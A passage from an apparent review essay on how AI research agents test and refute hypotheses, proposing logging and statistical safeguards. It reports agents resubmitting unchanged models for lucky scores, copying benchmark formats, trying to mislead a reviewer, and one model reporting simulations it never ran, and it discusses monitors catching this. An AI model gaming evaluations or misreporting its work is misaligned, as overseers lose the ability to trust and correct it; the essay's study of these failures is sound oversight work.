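### Whether newer models differ

The models behind the 68% figure date from 2024 and 2025, and later models are better at some parts of the task. In Gogleva and colleagues' experiments, Opus 4.6 scored 55% on diagnosis and GPT-4o scored 8%. But in Zhang and Li's test, the oldest and least accurate model, Haiku 4.5, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from changing its answer without reporting that evidence was missing, and the test included too few agents to establish a trend. The pattern would make sense if stronger models remember more and so rely less on the data they are given.

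Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both dropped ideas after weak tests, so this fault is not limited to old models or to one company. The researchers could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had restricted the model's abilities in AI research. Stronger models released since these studies may behave differently.

### Calculating with given probabilities

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the best evidence that a language model can do the Bayesian part of applying the rule. They invented worlds with eight protein classes and six possible experiments, and told each language model the prior probability of every class and the exact probability model for the results. Without step-by-step reasoning, the language models ended up assigning the true class a probability over 30 percentage points lower than did an ideal Bayesian who chose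 experiments independently. With reasoning, the open model Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal through all six experiments.

In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so a computer simulation has to approximate it. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without a way to run code, it reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation and came close to the ideal.

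An agent that has just ablated some heads has no such list of probabilities, so it must estimate for itself how likely the result would be if the hypothesis were true, and how likely if an auxiliary assumption had failed. In Gogleva and colleagues' experiment, models scored at least 88% on the full record when they had each fault's predictions, and at most 74% when they had to derive them. Filbry and colleagues also tested models in an animal guessing game where the models supplied their own likelihoods. But that test measured only whether the models' conclusions were consistent with those likelihoods, so a model could pass with wrong likelihoods.

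An agent can calculate correctly and still get the wrong probability if it starts from a wrong likelihood. Suppose it gives its hypothesis a probability of 0.5, runs the ablation with 25 conversations per condition, and gets a null result. It assumes that a true hypothesis would produce a null result only 10% of the time, and calculates a new probability of 0.09. But the experiment has a power of 0.29, so a true hypothesis would produce a null result 71% of the time, and the probability should have fallen only to 0.42. The agent doesn't need to guess this likelihood, because a program can calculate the power from the sample size and the smallest effect of interest. It is harder to automate an estimate of how likely a null result would be if other heads had compensated for the ablation.

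Filbry and colleagues also found that models contradict themselves between conversations. For example, a model might give a film a higher chance of scoring above 95% with critics than of scoring above 90%. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, more than half of the 30 sets of answers were inconsistent for nearly every model and type of error. When they asked the questions within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single set for Gemma-4-31B. Anthropic's agents start a fresh session for every new method. Agents that work this way should read their earlier probabilities from a log instead of estimating them again.

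### Frozen descriptions and lucky scores

Anthropic's August 2026 system takes several decisions away from the agent. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel on one kind of misbehaviour, such as deception. Each agent proposes a method, uses it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and submits the model to an evaluator that combines the scores from three to five benchmarks. A further benchmark, hidden from the agents, tests whether the improvement carries over to new cases. On that benchmark, models trained with the top-ranked method outscored the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour.

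A search ends after 48 hours or when scores level off. This stopping rule doesn't require the agents to judge the methods that scored badly, so they set those methods aside.

Before training, each agent writes a short paper that gives the reasons for its method, the training objective, the data and the settings. The system freezes this text before anyone sees a result and later publishes it unchanged, so the agent cannot invent a better rationale afterwards. One monitor checks the code for forbidden data, and another checks that the code matches the description. The evaluator does not score a method that either monitor has rejected.

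This resembles the dated plan that fixed error rates require. But the paper's listed contents include neither a predicted score nor a result that would count as failure, and an agent testing an explanation needs both.

After the runs, another monitor scanned all 1,601 trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's work on one method. Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4% of the total. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some agents did more than one of these. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitor might catch a smaller share of the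 cheating by agents that were.

Submitting the same model again resembles optional stopping, because the agent looks at one score before deciding whether to get another. But it raises the chance of false support even faster, because the agent keeps only its best score instead of analysing all its data together. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a lucky success, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one, compared with 25% for 20 looks at accumulating data. No statistical correction can work unless the log contains every attempt. A better evaluator would recognise an unchanged model and report the average of all its scores.

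An agent can use the same trick to make a true hypothesis look refuted. It can repeat the 25-conversation ablation until it gets a null result, which takes fewer than two attempts on average.

Even an honest search selects for luck to some extent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the winning score for each kind of misbehaviour is the best of about 150, which biases it upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would on average be more than two and a half standard deviations above their true level. They therefore also ran a separate behavioural audit that played no part in choosing the winner, and the chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison.

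### Two remedies

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a registry called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, in which an agent must enter each hypothesis with a probability. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence, and cannot delete earlier entries. The software accepts the verdict "supported" at a probability of 0.8 or more and "refuted" at 0.2 or less. If the agent cannot test a hypothesis any further, it labels the hypothesis "dormant" and gives a reason. Few other systems have a separate label for hypotheses set aside in this way.

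Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol with GPT-5.5 on three questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours. The agent gave every hypothesis a final label. A similar agent without the registry spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. This comparison overstates the registry's benefit, because changing a probability in the registry counts as updating a belief, and the other agent had no registry. Weaker models used the protocol less fully. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved on average, and in one run GPT-4.1 attached none of its results to a hypothesis.

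The software enforces the thresholds, but the agent supplies all the inputs. It estimates each new probability without having to calculate it, and certifies that its own experiment was sound. An agent that has lost interest in a hypothesis could enter 0.19, just below the 0.2 threshold for refutation. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up as supported, and Takahara and Mizoguchi accept that the agent may not have tested its favourites severely enough. The 0.2 threshold is also lenient for a shared log. In one example, the agent refuted a hypothesis at 0.16. If its probabilities were well calibrated, about one in six hypotheses at that level would be true.

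Multi-hypothesis failure attribution takes on Duhem's problem more directly. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, use it in a research system called SAGE, which handles a failed experiment in five steps:

1. If the run produced no measurement, SAGE tries to repair the code.
2. Otherwise, a language model proposes three to five explanations. Each must cite evidence from the run and blame either the method or the design of the experiment.
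3. A separate critic, with instructions to be sceptical, scores how serious each problem is.
4. A fixed rule turns the highest-scoring explanation into an action, which can range from a small adjustment to a new hypothesis.
5. A judge decides whether the run gave valid data. If it is at least 60% confident that the data are valid, SAGE must keep the hypothesis and refine the method.

SAGE obtained measurements on 11 of 12 research topics, while a version that wrote a single free-form reflection after each failure obtained them on five. Unrelated technical faults caused two of the simpler version's failures. On the other ten topics, SAGE succeeded on nine and the simpler version on five. SAGE is therefore better at getting broken experiments to run, but this doesn't prove that its explanations were right. Gogleva and colleagues' agents repaired many organisms whose faults they had misdiagnosed.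 Organisms with known faults would be a good test of SAGE's explanations.

The last step would have protected the hypotheses that the Opus 4.8 agents dropped after weak tests. As a rule for refutation, however, it protects hypotheses in the wrong cases. A valid and precise null result can refute a hypothesis, but SAGE keeps the hypothesis whenever the judge is confident that the data are valid, whether the experiment had a power of 30% or 99%. The hypothesis loses this protection if the data are invalid. SAGE replaced its hypothesis on only two topics, both times after a "phantom run", meaning a run without usable data. It then steers new proposals away from ideas that resemble the discarded one, so a bug could lead it to avoid a promising line of research. A better rule would take power into account and allow only a repair or an inconclusive verdict after an invalid run.

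### Errors that people cannot easily detect

According to Chen and colleagues, Bowkis and colleagues warned in May 2026 that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that people find hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets the researchers' errors go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues consider their own project safer because benchmarks chosen in advance, not people's opinions, determine whether a method works.

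Research on mechanistic hypotheses is only partly protected in this way. A person can check that the code switched off the right heads, but it is much harder to tell whether the agent overlooked a way the model could compensate. False refutations are especially hard to catch because nobody builds on an abandoned explanation, whereas people who build on a false one will probably notice at some point that it doesn't work.

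The people who run the agent can reduce the risk by moving as much of the procedure as possible into a program that the agent cannot change:

1. The program stores the hypothesis, the smallest effect of interest and the planned checks before the agent can run the main comparison.
2. It records every run, including crashes and repeats, so that the agent cannot leave any out.
3. It calculates the effect, the power and the confidence interval or e-value from the raw data.
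4. It accepts "refuted" only if the data exclude the smallest effect of interest and the raw output of every check is in the log. Otherwise the agent can choose only "inconclusive" or "set aside".

The program can also trigger a review after a long run of failures, which would have helped the agent that spent ten weeks improving an image-recognition network.

Some decisions still require judgement, because a program cannot easily tell whether the predicted effect follows from the hypothesis or whether the list of auxiliary assumptions is complete. POPPER uses a language model to judge a similar question, whether a test is relevant to the hypothesis. The program can at least require the agent to write down, before the experiment, what each rival explanation predicts. A second agent that has not seen the result can then derive the predictions independently. If the two agents' predictions differ,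 a person should look at the case before anyone records a refutation.

Operators can measure how often the whole arrangement fails by giving the agent some hypotheses they already know to be true. If the agent tests 59 of these and refutes none, the operators can be 95% confident that it refutes fewer than 5% of true hypotheses of that kind. Published mechanisms are a poor choice because the agent may remember them, as Zhang and Li's agents apparently remembered the genes. Small models whose mechanisms were built in by programmers, like two of those that Shi and colleagues tested, avoid this problem but may be easier to understand than real models.

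Operators can also retest a random sample of refuted hypotheses with larger experiments and different code. If one in ten refutations is wrong and each retest of a wrong one has a 90% chance of revealing the mistake, 20 retests have about an 85% chance of revealing at least one.
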